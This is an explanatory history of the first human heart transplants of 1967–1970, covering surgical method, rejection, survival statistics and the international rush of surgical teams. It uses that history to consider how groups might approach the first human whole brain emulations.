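# The 1968 rush of heart transplants, the halt that followed, and what they suggest about the first human brain emulations

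## What was the first human heart transplant, and why compare it with brain emulation?

A heart transplant replaces a patient's failing heart with one from a donor. Christiaan Barnard, a South African surgeon, led the first such operation between two human beings at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. Within about eighteen months, more than forty surgical teams had tried it. Most of their patients died within months, and nearly all the teams stopped, although no authority had ordered them to. In his foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque* (1970), the proceedings of a Montreal symposium, the physician Yves Morin found it curious that so many teams had taken up such a dangerous operation at the same time and then dropped it at the same time, apparently for good. But a few centers continued, a better drug against rejection became available around 1980, and today 85 to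 90 percent of recipients live for at least a year, according to Merck Manuals' *Heart Transplantation*.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Running one of a human brain for the first time would be a medical and scientific milestone similar to the first human heart transplant. Would groups competing to do it behave as the heart surgeons did, and would failure stop them? To answer that, we first need to establish what the surgeons did and did not know in 1967.

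### How surgeons replace a heart

A surgeon can remove a patient's heart only if something else keeps the blood moving, and a heart-lung machine does this. Tubes carry blood from the patient's great veins to the machine, which adds oxygen, and a pump returns it to the aorta, the body's main artery. Barnard learned to use the machine in Minneapolis in the 1950s, when only a handful of hospitals in the world had one.

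Eight large vessels meet at the heart. Two veins bring blood back from the body, four bring it from the lungs, and two arteries carry it away. Joining all eight takes time, and a heart without a blood supply deteriorates quickly. Norman Shumway's team at Stanford University therefore left the back walls of the old heart's atria (the two upper chambers) in place, with the six veins still attached. The surgeon sews the donor's atria to these walls and then joins the two arteries, making four seams. Time magazine's cover story on the Cape Town operation reported that this shortcut had cut the operating time almost in half. Shumway had not invented it alone. *History of Heart Transplantation* (Stolf, 2017) traces the left atrial seam to a team in Maryland and the right atrial seam to Cass and Brock at Guy's Hospital in London. The surgeon does not reconnect the nerves. The heart generates its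 own beat, and adrenal hormones in the blood speed it up when the body needs more blood.

### Rejection, and what kidneys had taught

Sewing in the new heart was easier than keeping the recipient's immune system from attacking it. Cells carry surface molecules called antigens, which differ from person to person, and the immune system attacks cells whose antigens it does not recognize. When it attacks a transplanted organ, this is called rejection, which is acute if it comes within days or months and chronic if it develops over years. Rejection is milder when the donor's and recipient's antigens match more closely (Elliott 2017).

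Surgeons had first encountered rejection in kidney transplants. The earliest ones at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston failed in the early 1950s. Joseph Murray's transplant between identical twins at the same hospital succeeded in 1954, because the immune system of one twin does not treat the other's tissue as foreign. Few patients have a twin, so doctors looked for ways to weaken the immune system. They tried X-rays, then the drug azathioprine combined with cortisone-like steroids. By the mid-1960s they had also tried antilymphocyte globulin, a preparation of antibodies raised in horses or other animals that destroy the white blood cells responsible for rejection. Such treatment, called immunosuppression, also weakens the patient's defenses against infection, because the same white cells fight germs. Doctors therefore have to give enough to prevent the loss of the organ, but not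 so much that an ordinary germ can kill the patient.

Kidney transplant results were improving fast when surgeons began transplanting human hearts. In *Human cardiac transplantation*, the Houston heart surgeon Michael De Bakey (1968) reported that one-year survival after a kidney transplant between unrelated people had until recently been 21 percent, but was as high as 95 percent in a few centers that had adopted better tissue matching and newer drugs. He gave two reasons for not applying these figures to the heart. A kidney can lose much of its tissue to rejection and still work, while a heart with that much damage may not keep the patient alive. And a patient whose new kidney fails can use an artificial kidney until another organ is available, but in 1968 there was no artificial heart that could do the same.

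### Dogs and a chimpanzee

Surgeons had been transplanting hearts between dogs for sixty years. In Chicago in 1905, Alexis Carrel and Charles Guthrie sewed a small dog's heart into the neck of a larger one, and it beat until the blood in it clotted. In 1933, Frank Mann's group kept hearts transplanted this way beating for four days on average and concluded, as Carrel had, that surgical technique was not the reason they failed.

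In December 1959, Shumway and his colleague Richard Lower replaced dogs' hearts outright, and the animals recovered. *Laboratory and Clinical Studies of Cardiac Transplantation* (Lower, Kemp and colleagues, 1969) reports that without any drugs the dogs lived for 4 to 21 days and behaved almost normally until rejection killed them. So a heart with all its nerves cut could carry the whole circulation. The team then found an early sign of rejection, a drop in the voltage of the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. Each time the voltage fell, they gave high doses of azathioprine and a steroid for a short time, then tapered them. A few dogs treated this way lived for more than a year.

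Most did not. Drugs failed to control a quarter to 30 percent of the rejection crises, and infection was often inevitable in dogs that needed high doses for a long time. When the team examined the animals that had lived longer than three months, every one had thickened coronary arteries, the vessels that feed the heart muscle, and in some of the longest survivors a few of these were nearly closed. Lower and colleagues had presented these results in 1967. They hoped that closer matching and antilymphocyte globulin would give human patients a better course, but by 1969 they said this hope had not been entirely realized. De Bakey estimated that only about 20 percent of animals with transplanted hearts, across laboratories, had reached three months. The dog experiments had shown that the operation was possible but gave rather little reason to expect that a patient would live long after it.

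James Hardy of the University of Mississippi had already transplanted an animal's heart into a human. His group had done well over a hundred transplants in dogs, and others in calves and monkeys, before a suitable patient appeared in January 1964. The patient was a 68-year-old man in irreversible shock after a heart attack. *The ‘first’ heart transplant* (Morris, 2017) names him as Boyd Rush. The hospital had a possible donor, a patient with severe brain damage on a ventilator, but Hardy's rule was to wait until a donor's heart stopped, and this one kept beating. He used the heart of a large chimpanzee instead. By his own account in *La transplantation cardiaque*, it maintained the patient's blood pressure for about an hour. Hardy blamed the failure on the patient's condition before surgery and the modest size of the chimpanzee's heart. He saw no sign of acute rejection under the microscope,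 though it would be unlikely after only an hour. The family had signed a document stating that any heart transplant would be the first in man.

### The operation in Cape Town

According to *the timeline* from the Heart of Cape Town Museum, Shumway told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 1967 that the way was clear for a human trial, and two weeks later Lower showed surgeons in Chicago a film of a dog that had lived 15 months with a new heart.

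Barnard had prepared less. He had practiced the operation on dogs but made little attempt to keep them alive, because he mainly wanted to master the technique (Cooper, 2018, *Christiaan Barnard*). He had spent three months in Richmond, Virginia, learning immunosuppression from the kidney surgeon David Hume and watching Lower's experiments. Back in Cape Town, he performed one successful kidney transplant and considered himself ready. His two main assistants on the night of the operation had never seen a heart transplant, even in a dog. He told neither the hospital's superintendent nor his head of department beforehand.

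His patient was Louis Washkansky, a grocer aged between 53 and 55 (published accounts differ). Heart attacks had destroyed much of his heart muscle. He was diabetic and so swollen with fluid that doctors had drained his legs through needles, and the punctures had become infected. Brink and Hassoulas (2009), in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, call him far from an ideal recipient by present standards. His cardiologists expected him to live only weeks. Barnard offered him two days to consider the transplant, but he agreed within two minutes.

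On the afternoon of 2 December, a car struck Denise Darvall, aged 25, and her mother as they crossed a street. Her mother died at once. Neurosurgeons at Groote Schuur judged Darvall's brain injury beyond recovery, and her father consented to the use of her heart and kidneys. South African law left it to a physician to declare death, so Barnard might have removed her heart while it was still beating, but he wanted to avoid legal trouble, which surgeons elsewhere soon faced. With a state forensic pathologist in the room, his team switched off the ventilator and waited about six minutes until her heart stopped.

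The surgeons then opened her chest, connected her to a heart-lung machine and cooled her heart with oxygenated blood. Her blood group, O-negative, was compatible with Washkansky's, but the laboratory had no time to compare their white cells to estimate how strongly he would reject the organ. In the next room, Barnard removed most of Washkansky's heart, leaving the back of the atria. It was the first time he had seen a human chest without a heart. He sewed in the donor heart, atria first and then the arteries. It quivered without pumping until he gave it an electric shock. The heart was too weak the first two times he tried to take Washkansky off his heart-lung machine, but on the third attempt the blood pressure held. The operation had lasted nearly five hours.

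To prevent rejection, the doctors gave Washkansky azathioprine and steroids and irradiated the new heart with gamma rays from a small cobalt unit in his room. *Heart Transplant* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) also lists actinomycin C. For more than a week he seemed to be recovering very well. His swelling went down, he ate a normal meal after 36 hours, and he gave a radio interview. After about twelve days he worsened, and shadows appeared on his lung X-rays. These could have meant infection, which called for less immunosuppression, or rejection, which called for more. Barnard had learned from Hume to expect a lung reaction to rejection, an idea that later work disproved, so he increased the drugs. Washkansky in fact had pneumonia in both lungs, and he died on 21 December, eighteen days after the operation. A few days later, the *South African Medical Journal* published Barnard's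 interim report of "a successful operation".

Accounts disagree on whether rejection contributed to the first recipient's death. Masarone and colleagues list acute rejection alongside pneumonia. Cooper, who knew Barnard and cites the pathologist's findings, reports that the autopsy found no signs of rejection in the heart and no fault in the stitching. Brink and Hassoulas, writing from Barnard's old department, also attribute the death to pneumonia and blood poisoning. The account without rejection is better supported. If that is right, the patient died from treatment for a rejection he did not have, and his new heart was sound and the last of his organs to fail.

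### An infant in Brooklyn, and the first patient to go home

Adrian Kantrowitz performed the second operation three days after the first, at the Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn. His team had sent telegrams to 500 hospitals asking for a newborn with anencephaly, a malformation in which most of the brain is missing, and one arrived from Philadelphia. The recipient was a boy less than three weeks old with a fatal heart defect. (Reports at the time called it tricuspid atresia, while later reviews called it Ebstein's anomaly. Both affect the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart.) Heart-lung machines were not suitable for such a small body, so the surgeons cooled the boy to 15 °C so that his organs could survive without circulation during the operation. The new heart beat well at first but stopped after six and a half hours, far too early for rejection to be the cause. Kantrowitz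 told reporters that the attempt was an "unequivocal failure" and that he did not know why it had failed.

Barnard operated again on 2 January 1968, on Philip Blaiberg, a retired dentist in his late fifties. Blaiberg went home on the 74th day, the first heart recipient to leave a hospital. At the Montreal symposium in June 1969, Barnard recalled asking him when the operation had become worthwhile. Blaiberg had answered that it was thirty minutes afterward, "because then I could breathe again". He lived for nineteen months after the operation, and Brink and Hassoulas think his survival did more than anything else to persuade doctors that heart transplants had a future. At autopsy his coronary arteries were severely diseased. This was the same chronic rejection that Lower had found in his dogs, though doctors took it for something new. Time's *Transplants* reported after Blaiberg's death that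 Barnard conceded medicine could so far control rejection but not prevent it.

### What a whole brain emulation would be

To make an emulation, researchers would first scan a brain finely enough to trace its neurons and the connections between them. This map, called a connectome, would not be enough, because what a brain does also depends on the strength of each connection and the type of each cell. The most detailed scanning methods work on thin slices of preserved tissue, so the person would have to be dead first. The researchers would then build a model, a very large set of equations for how each neuron responds to incoming signals, when it fires, and how its connections change with experience. Finally, they would run the model on a computer, with artificial signals in place of those from the eyes and ears and a simulated or robotic body to move. A successful emulation would remember,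 reason and react as that person had. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a model could be conscious. If it could, the first run would be an experiment on a person, much as Washkansky's operation was. The emulation would wake with the memories of someone who had perhaps agreed to the scan, but the emulation would bear the consequences of any mistake. Wrong connection strengths might leave it confused or in pain, and possibly unable to tell anyone. Time wrote in 1967 that the heart is nothing more than a pump, and that no surgeon had seriously considered transplanting a brain because this would be "akin to transplanting a person". Emulation aims to do that, with a computer as the new body. The two subjects also differ in what they stand to lose. Washkansky was going to die within weeks anyway, whereas a conscious emulation would not exist without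 the run, and a bad run could create suffering where there had been none.

Animal experiments can answer only some of the questions in either field. De Bakey wrote that however well a treatment works in the laboratory, its value for patients is unknown until somebody tries it on a human being. Animal experiments may leave even more unanswered for emulation. Anyone can see whether a dog with a new heart lives or dies, but an emulated mouse might run a maze correctly while its makers still had no way to ask what, if anything, the run was like.

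## How many transplants followed, and how long did the patients live?

Barnard's first operation and Kantrowitz's were the only heart transplants of 1967. Surgeons performed about a hundred in 1968, half as many in 1969 and only 16 in 1970. Brink and Hassoulas give yearly totals, together with the number of patients who lived for at least a month, a year and two years:

| | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | All three years |
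|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 102 | 48 | 16 | 166 |
| Alive after 1 month | 54 | 28 | 10 | 92 (55%) |
| Alive after 1 year | 19 | 7 | 4 | 30 (18%) |
| Alive after 2 years | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 (11%) |

One-month survival rose a little each year, from 53 to 58 to 63 percent. One-year survival fell from 19 to 15 percent and then rose to 25, but the last figure is based on only 16 patients. These numbers are weak evidence that the operation was becoming much safer.

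### How many operations, and how many teams

Other authors give different totals, mostly because they stopped counting at different dates. Charles Friedberg, a cardiologist at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, told the Montreal symposium that 130 people had received a new heart by 6 May 1969, two of them twice, which makes 132 operations. A team from Toronto counted 133 at the same meeting, and Morin, in his foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque*, wrote of more than 130 cases. According to Medical Xpress' *The Journal of Heart and Lung Transplantation* (2017), surgeons performed 150 transplants in 1968 and 1969, which is the sum of 102 and 48. Counts for 1968 alone range from 100 to 105, perhaps because authors disagreed about whether to include second transplants, animal hearts or the operations of December 1967.

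These totals also show when the pace dropped. Surgeons had done about 104 transplants by the end of 1968, so they must have done about 28 in the first four months of 1969 and only about 20 in the remaining eight. The pace therefore fell from eight or nine a month in 1968 to roughly seven in early 1969, and then to two or three. These figures are rough because the lists may differ by a few operations, but the drop is too large to be a counting error.

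The number of teams depends on what counts as a team. Morin wrote of more than forty, while Medical Xpress gives fifty. The surgeons at three Toronto hospitals, for example, could be counted as one team or three, because they shared a laboratory for tissue typing but each hospital decided for itself to begin, chose its own patients and used its own technique.

Friedberg counted surgeons instead, and found that they had shared the work unevenly. In the United States, 24 surgeons had done 74 transplants, and three of them had done 44. Elsewhere, four surgeons had done 22 of the 58 transplants. These seven people had performed 66 of the world's 132 heart transplants, or half, while 35 surgeons had each done just one. The rest had mostly done two or three, which puts the total at a little over fifty surgeons, about two-thirds of whom had done only one transplant.

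Some other teams did only a few transplants. In Zurich, Åke Senning transplanted two hearts in 1969, and both patients lived only a few weeks. The hospital did not try again until 1985, according to *50 Years of Heart Transplantation* (2018).

Forty-five of Friedberg's 130 patients died within a week of surgery. He regarded these as essentially surgical deaths and thought they should be judged in light of how many surgeons were doing the operation for the first time. Inexperience plausibly contributed, but we cannot tell how much, because he did not compare the patients of surgeons who did only one transplant with those of the seven busiest. The busiest surgeons also lost patients in the first days.

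### Survival across all the centers

The most careful early estimate came from a registry that the American College of Surgeons and the US National Institutes of Health had set up in Chicago. Barnard had planned his own registry in Cape Town, but dropped the plan when the American one opened. John Bergan and Donald Kayhoe presented the American registry's first results in Montreal, covering every heart transplant from January 1964 to May 1969.

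Many of these patients were still alive in May 1969, some of them only days or weeks after surgery. Leaving them out would waste information, and nobody could know how long they would live. Bergan and Kayhoe therefore estimated actuarial survival, which counts each patient for as long as doctors have observed him. A man who had his operation two months earlier contributes to the estimate for one month but not to the estimate for six. The middle column gives the figures they published in *La transplantation cardiaque*, and the last column gives the deaths that follow from them:

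| Time after surgery | Estimated share alive | Deaths since the row above, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 85% | 15 |
| 48 hours | 75% | 10 |
| 7 days | 58% | 17 |
| 14 days | 53% | 5 |
| 28 days | 52% | 1 |
| 3 months | 31% | 21 |
| 6 months | 15% | 16 |
| 9 months | 7% | 8 |

Patients died in two waves, with a lull between them. Four in ten died in the first week, but nine in ten of those alive after one week were still alive after four. Then the deaths resumed. Of all patients, 52 percent were alive at 28 days and 15 percent at six months, so a patient who was alive at 28 days had about a 29 percent chance of reaching six months.

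The registry's figures slightly understate survival for an ordinary patient, because Bergan and Kayhoe included three animal hearts (among them the one Hardy used), two second transplants, and one transplant of a heart and both lungs. Friedberg's own count was somewhat higher, with 35 percent of patients alive at three months and 18 percent at six, even though his method should have made survival look worse. He left out living patients whose surgery was too recent, but kept patients who had died in the same period.

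The two counts differ most on first-week survival, which is 65 percent in Friedberg and 58 percent in the registry. Even if the patients in all six unusual cases had died within days, their deaths would explain less than half of this gap. We should probably allow for an error of several percentage points in either count.

The estimate for nine months was further off. The figure of 7 percent rested on few patients, because only those who had received a heart by August 1968 could have been followed for nine months by May 1969. Of the 102 patients who received hearts in 1968, 19 lived for at least a year, so at least that share were alive at nine months. The registry's figure of 15 percent at six months was probably too low as well. Surgeons deciding in 1969 whether to continue therefore had an estimate that later proved too low, although actual survival was also poor.

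### Montreal, Houston, Cape Town and Paris

Results varied widely between hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, Pierre Grondin's team gave nine patients new hearts between 31 May and 29 November 1968. The first patient died after 42 hours. His donor's heart was small, had repeatedly lacked oxygen while the donor was dying, and could not carry the circulation alone. The team then changed how it cooled and protected the donor heart, and the remaining eight hearts all worked well from the start. One of these eight patients needed a five-hour operation on his abdominal aorta a day and a half after the transplant, and his new heart kept his blood pressure steady throughout. He died of a stroke on the eleventh day. The other seven lived for more than a month, the longest for 156 days, and died mostly of rejection or infection. All nine patients had died by the time Grondin hosted the symposium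 in June 1969.

Denton Cooley in Houston had the largest series in the world. By the time of the symposium he had performed 20 transplants in 19 patients. Three were alive, one only three days after surgery. His longest-surviving patient had died after almost nine months. Cooley also attempted operations that few others did. He gave a two-month-old baby a heart and two lungs, and the baby lived for 14 hours. When another patient's heart failed during an operation to repair it, Cooley replaced it with a mechanical pump, which kept the man alive for 64 hours until a donor was available. The man died 32 hours after receiving the human heart. Cooley's results are consistent with Morin's remark in *La transplantation cardiaque* that the largest series did not necessarily have the longest survivals.

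Barnard operated much less often. By June 1969 he had done five transplants, and all of the patients except Washkansky were still alive, eighteen months, nine months, two months and six weeks after surgery. Brink and Hassoulas followed his first ten patients until they died, and four lived for more than eighteen months. Two of those four lived far longer than expected in 1969, Dorothy Fisher for 12 or 13 years (accounts differ) and Dirk van Zyl for 23.

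Charles Dubost in Paris operated on only three patients. One died of a sudden cardiac arrest after 20 hours. The other two lived for 17 and 13 months, whereas none of the nine patients in Montreal had survived a year. Dubost accepted only donors whose white blood cells matched the recipient's reasonably well, and some of his patients died waiting for a match. He credited his results partly to this matching and partly to the sterile unit where he kept patients after surgery.

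He may have been right, but three patients are too few to prove it. Luck can produce large differences between groups this small. If every patient at every hospital had an 18 percent chance of living for six months, as in Friedberg's count, all nine patients at a center would die before six months about one time in six (0.82⁹ ≈ 0.17). Montreal's record therefore does not show that its surgeons were worse than others.

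The same reasoning applies to Cape Town. If each patient had an 18 percent chance of living for a year, at least four out of ten would do so about one time in eleven. This is less likely, so Barnard's team may really have done something better. But half of his ten operations came after the symposium, when doctors everywhere had more experience.

Results in other small series were mixed. At the University of Michigan, all three recipients were alive in June 1969, the first nine months after surgery. Lower had transplanted four human hearts in Richmond. Three of the recipients had died of acute rejection, and the other was then the third-longest-surviving heart recipient in the world. A surgeon who had done only one or two transplants could learn very little from his own results about whether to continue.

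### How the survivors lived

Blaiberg was the best-known survivor, and newspapers presented him as a man restored to health. His doctors' report in *La transplantation cardiaque* describes a more mixed recovery. At home he lived quietly, worked on his hobbies and wrote his autobiography. In the fifth month his body began to reject the heart again. During treatment he caught a bacterial infection that spread to his blood and the lining of his brain, and he spent another 124 days in the hospital. He spent at least a third of the nineteen months he lived after the transplant there. By the spring of 1969 he had heart failure again, with sudden attacks of breathlessness.

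Fifteen months after the transplant, measurements suggested that Blaiberg's new heart was working no better than the one Barnard had removed. Before the operation, his own heart pumped 1.94 liters of blood a minute for each square meter of his body surface. The new heart pumped 1.6 liters on the 157th day, shortly after the second rejection crisis, and 2 liters after fifteen months. The pressure in his veins, which rises when the heart cannot keep up, had doubled.

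Blaiberg nevertheless felt that he had gained enormously. His doctors admitted they found it hard to say how disabled he was, partly because the steroids he took to prevent rejection also made him euphoric. His opinion of his own life should count for a lot, but other patients could not conclude from his cheerfulness that a transplant would give them a well-functioning heart.

Some patients recovered enough to lead active lives. Petrus Smith, whom Barnard operated on in September 1968, left the hospital after 38 days and was soon fit enough to play in an exhibition tennis match against professionals. His donor's high blood pressure had made her heart unusually thick and strong. A 54-year-old man in Toronto, who had been unable to do much physical activity for three years because of heart disease, was walking two miles a day and jogging short distances three months after his transplant. He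 later increased the distance to three or four miles and could climb three flights of stairs without losing his breath. He was still well after thirteen months. Cooley's first patient, a 47-year-old accountant, also led an unusually active life for several months, but then his body rejected the heart. Cooley gave him another on the 200th day, and he died within three days.

Survivors needed continuing medical care even when they felt well. They took large doses of steroids, which made their faces and necks swell and weakened their bones. The longest survivor in Montreal broke a vertebra. Dubost's first patient developed diabetes, and X-rays showed that his spine was losing calcium. He also had three rejection crises. Two caused no symptoms, and doctors noticed them only because they were recording his electrocardiogram regularly. Dubost said a kind of umbilical cord tied recipients to their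 medical team, and he did not think anyone could ever cut it. He and his colleague Jean-Paul Cachera concluded that the necessary care was possible only in a hospital and seemed incompatible with sending patients home early. Both of their long-term survivors died suddenly after doctors had described their condition as good.

The treatment could also affect the mind. The Stanford team reported psychotic reactions in five of its survivors. William Killops, Barnard's fourth patient, became severely depressed and then delusional, probably because of the steroids. One of the three recipients in Michigan had major psychiatric problems.

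Nobody could have told from the first weeks which patients would live longest. Dorothy Fisher was 37 when she received her heart in April 1969, after three operations on a damaged valve had failed. Within a month the right side of the new heart was failing, she had become allergic to the antilymphocyte globulin, and she had a severe herpes infection. Nothing in her doctors' report to the symposium suggested that she would outlive nearly every other patient in it by more than a decade. Van Zyl, Barnard's sixth patient, had an easier time. He went back to work within three months and did not miss a day until he retired fifteen years later.

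## Why did so many hospitals try the operation within a year?

When Barnard operated in December 1967, teams at more than 20 centers were already prepared to do the same. According to Time, some had been ready for years and lacked only a suitable donor and recipient at the same moment. The Conversation reports that three of the four surgeons competing to be first came within hours of operating in the summer of 1967, but none went ahead.

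Bad luck with donors cannot fully explain why other teams had not operated before Barnard. Nobody had transplanted a heart from one person to another before 3 December 1967, but surgeons had done it 24 times by 2 July 1968, according to Glyantsev's *Phenomenon of Demikhov* (2021), part of a history of Soviet transplant research. Fatal head injuries had not suddenly become more common, so something else must have held the teams back, and Barnard's operation in Cape Town removed it. Within days, *Time* guessed that surgeons who had not wanted the risks of going first would now try. The first surgeon to cut out a living patient's heart would have had to defend himself alone if the new one had failed to beat, whereas later surgeons could point to a precedent.

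### What a hospital needed to begin

A center that already did open-heart surgery had almost everything the operation required: a heart-lung machine, people who could run it, and surgeons used to sewing large vessels. Shumway and Lower had published their method in 1960, and both Barnard and Kantrowitz used it. Most of the surgeons who met in Montreal in 1969 had followed it too, with small changes.

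Events in Moscow show how much the heart-lung machine mattered. Vladimir Demikhov, a biologist at an emergency hospital there, had been transplanting dogs' hearts since the 1940s. By 1960 he had given 250 dogs a second heart, according to Glyantsev, Shabunts and Chernenko (2022). At a meeting in March 1968, he asked whether his institute's intensive care unit planned to buy a heart-lung machine. It did not, and Demikhov said that a heart could not be transplanted without one. Nobody disagreed. Barnard had far less experience with animals. According to The New Atlantis (2007), his total was a few dozen dogs, none of which lived more than ten days. But he had the machine and a team that used it routinely.

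Neither the published method nor the machine could control rejection, and some teams prepared mainly by practising the surgery, which others had already worked out. In 1967, Viktor Savelyev's group in Moscow did 43 heart transplants in dogs without immunosuppression, because it wanted to work out the surgery. Barnard's dog experiments were also mainly surgical practice, although he had studied immunosuppression separately with the kidney surgeons in Richmond. A team that trained only on such experiments could become good at the operation but learn almost nothing about keeping a recipient alive for a month.

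Surgeons needed no license to transplant a heart, and they wanted to keep it that way. In March 1968 the US Senate was considering a proposal by Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota for a presidential commission to evaluate medical research. Some surgeons feared that the commission would rule on each transplant. Barnard, who was touring the United States, testified against it. When a senator objected that the public paid for these operations, he answered that the public also pays for wars, but generals make the decisions. Time reported that he said he was not competing with American surgeons, then warned that a commission would within a few years leave them "so far behind that they would never be able to catch up with me". Barnard had done two heart transplants by then, while Shumway had been studying the operation for almost a decade.

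Barnard's old teacher Owen Wangensteen argued more calmly, telling the senators that researchers with federal money already needed a supervisory committee's approval before they tried a new operation on patients. Such a committee could stop a particular project, but it did not limit how many hospitals could start one.

The law did make it harder to use donor hearts. American doctors considered a donor dead only after all heart activity had stopped, and by then the organ was usually unsuitable, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* (2017). Soviet rules forbade a forensic autopsy until thirty minutes after a doctor had declared death, which was a problem because most donors were accident victims. These rules probably delayed some teams, but they did not make the operation impossible. Barnard and later the surgeons in São Paulo waited for the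 donor's heart to stop, then revived it with blood from a heart-lung machine.

### Patients with little else to try

The surgeons said they operated because their patients were dying and nothing else could save them. In *Heart transplantation—report of a case* (1969), a team at the Cleveland Clinic wrote that a new heart offered selected patients a chance of survival. Its first recipient was a 49-year-old man who had done heavy labor until 1967 and could not work after October of that year. The team tried drugs and rest for months before operating. He went home in June 1968 moderately improved, but he stayed in bed, had several attacks of acute heart failure, and received a transplant in September. The team justified the operation by citing the Stanford dog experiments and what it called Barnard's "recent successful clinical results".

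Glyantsev (2023), in another article in his history, reports how long 27 such patients in the Soviet Union lived without a transplant. Surgeons had selected them as possible recipients in 1968 and 1969. They lived about six months on average. The eight with combined heart defects averaged nine months, the thirteen with coronary disease five and a half months, and the six with severe inflammation of the heart muscle a little under four months.

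So the surgeons were right that these patients would soon die. It is less clear that a transplant gave them more time, because only about half of all recipients were alive after four weeks. The comparison is rough, since surgeons may have operated on the sickest patients first. The Soviet figures also appeared only in 1971, too late to influence anyone in 1968. Still, they do not suggest that a typical recipient gained time.

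Doctors could also be wrong about a particular patient. Before Hardy used the chimpanzee heart in 1964, he had considered another recipient, a man who seemed to be dying after a heart attack but recovered enough to go home. And some patients may have had other options. Three-quarters of the recipients had severe coronary disease, and at the Montreal symposium the surgeon Arthur Vineberg proposed treating such people with operations that bring more blood to the heart muscle. These operations killed about 15 percent of patients, and not everyone with a failing heart could have survived one.

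### The first attempts in six countries

Barnard had taken the world's first heart transplant, but surgeons elsewhere could still be first in their country or on their continent. Among those who did so in 1968 were these six:

| City | Lead surgeon | Date in 1968 | What happened to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | P. K. Sen | 16 February | Died within hours |
| Paris | Christian Cabrol | 27 April | Died after 53 hours |
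| London | Donald Ross | 3 May | Lived 45 days |
| São Paulo | Euryclides Zerbini | 26 May | Lived 28 days |
| Bratislava | Karol Šiška | 9 July | Died of bleeding soon after surgery |
| Leningrad | Alexander Vishnevsky | 4 November | Died soon after surgery |

The clearest evidence of what changed surgeons' minds comes from São Paulo. Euclydes Marques and a group of medical students transplanted hearts in 30 dogs there between 1962 and 1964. Their hospital twice considered a proposal to operate on a patient, and both times senior doctors judged it premature. Noedir Stolf, who worked on the dog experiments, describes these events in *Reflections Upon 55 Years of the First Human Heart Transplant in Brazil* (2024). His later essay, *Christiaan Neethling Barnard* (2026), adds that Zerbini himself had thought it too early. Zerbini changed his mind on 4 December 1967, the day after the Cape Town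 operation.

Washkansky had then lived with his new heart for only about a day, so nobody could know yet whether the operation would help him. The only new medical fact was that a human heart could start beating again in another person's chest and carry the circulation. Zerbini's team still spent almost six months before operating discussing how to choose patients and donors, preserve the heart and suppress the immune system. The team's first recipient died of rejection that the drugs could not control. The second lived for more than a year and the third for 60 days.

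In Bombay, Sen had practiced on dogs for several years and visited leading hospitals in the United States and the Soviet Union, mostly with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. He became the fourth surgeon in the world to transplant a human heart, before anyone in Britain, France or the Soviet Union. The patient died, but the *Times of India* still wrote proudly that "Indian doctors have the ability" to perform the operation, according to The Wire (2018), an Indian news site. N. Banerjee, who edited the *Journal of the Indian Medical Association*, argued that India must undertake such risky and expensive operations to narrow the gap with the rest of the world. Another surgeon warned that colleagues eager to make India known for heart surgery might end up recklessly risking patients' lives. Sen tried again in September, and that patient also died within hours.

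In Paris, the government had made the operation possible with a decree that defined death by the loss of brain function. Cabrol operated three days later, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. It was the first heart transplant in Europe. His patient, Clovis Roblain, was 66 and died when a clot blocked an artery in his lungs.

Ross operated in London six days after Cabrol. Members of his team posed for photographers with "I'm Backing Britain" signs, the slogan of a patriotic campaign that year, and wore neckties decorated with a heart. The *Sunday Telegraph* asked whether surgeons were now holding "a gruesome kind of medical Olympic Games". Its editorial, quoted in The Press' *British Team Criticised* (1968), also accused South African politicians of using Barnard's work as propaganda. It said that President de Gaulle had pushed for the change in French law to get France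 into the race. The *Observer* also worried that doctors might be drawn into international competition.

Prestige alone was not enough to put a country among the first. The Soviet Union was competing with the United States in space, and several of its institutes were experimenting with heart transplants. But the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who was a surgeon himself, said in January 1968 that he doubted the first recipients would survive. He wanted Soviet surgeons to work carefully and concentrate on an artificial heart. So the first transplant in the Eastern bloc took place in Czechoslovakia, where Šiška's team had been looking for a donor for two months and three patients had died waiting. Vishnevsky operated in Leningrad in November, eleven months after Barnard's operation, and Soviet surgeons did not complete another transplant until 1971. Nikolai Amosov in Kyiv said he was also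 ready to operate, but he did not.

### Publicity and rivalry

Journalists gave the surgeons far more attention than doctors usually get. The mass media called 1968 the "Year of the Transplant", according to Fox and Swazey's *Heart Transplant Moratorium*. When Ross operated, the *Observer* printed a plan of the two operating rooms with dots for the surgeons and nurses, The Spectator reported in 1968. *Surgical Emotions* describes how newspapers and television in France strengthened the operation's medical reputation and won public support for it. That support could matter even to a surgeon who did not care about fame, because he needed patients who would accept the risk and families who would agree to donate a heart.

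Shumway did not want the publicity. Spyros Andreopoulos, who ran Stanford's medical news office, recalls in *Former news chief recalls the media hoopla* (2006) that Shumway was relieved when Barnard went first. He thought his own team could now work quietly and say nothing until it had published its first ten cases. But on 6 January 1968, a reporter at a wedding noticed that guests from the transplant team had received an emergency call. About 50 journalists were outside the news office that night, and more than 150 by the third day. Some tried to climb the hospital walls to look into the operating room. Shumway gave one press conference, at which he said that the team had perhaps reached first base, and turned down invitations from national television programs.

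Other surgeons were easier to find. The Spectator (1969) partly blamed surgeons for the excessive coverage, because a doctor can decline a television studio's call.

Some of the rivalries were local. In Houston, Cooley and De Bakey had once been colleagues and now led competing teams. By September 1968 Cooley had seven living heart recipients, and Time reported that De Bakey's team had just transplanted a lung, after nine attempts by others had failed. The two men fell out openly in 1969 over the mechanical heart that Cooley implanted that April. Their rivalry may have contributed to Houston's many transplants, though the reason Cooley later gave was that his team had been impressed by its first results.

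### Why failure came too late to warn other teams

A surgeon knew within minutes whether the new heart would beat, and the newspapers could report it the next morning. Washkansky woke up an hour after his operation. That week C. Walton Lillehei, a heart surgeon who had taught Barnard in Minnesota, called the operation "a fantastic piece of surgery, no matter what happens later". But whether the patient benefited depended on what happened later, and rejection and infection often took weeks or months to kill. A team considering transplants in the spring of 1968 could therefore see a number of operations that had gone well, but only a few patients whose final outcome was known.

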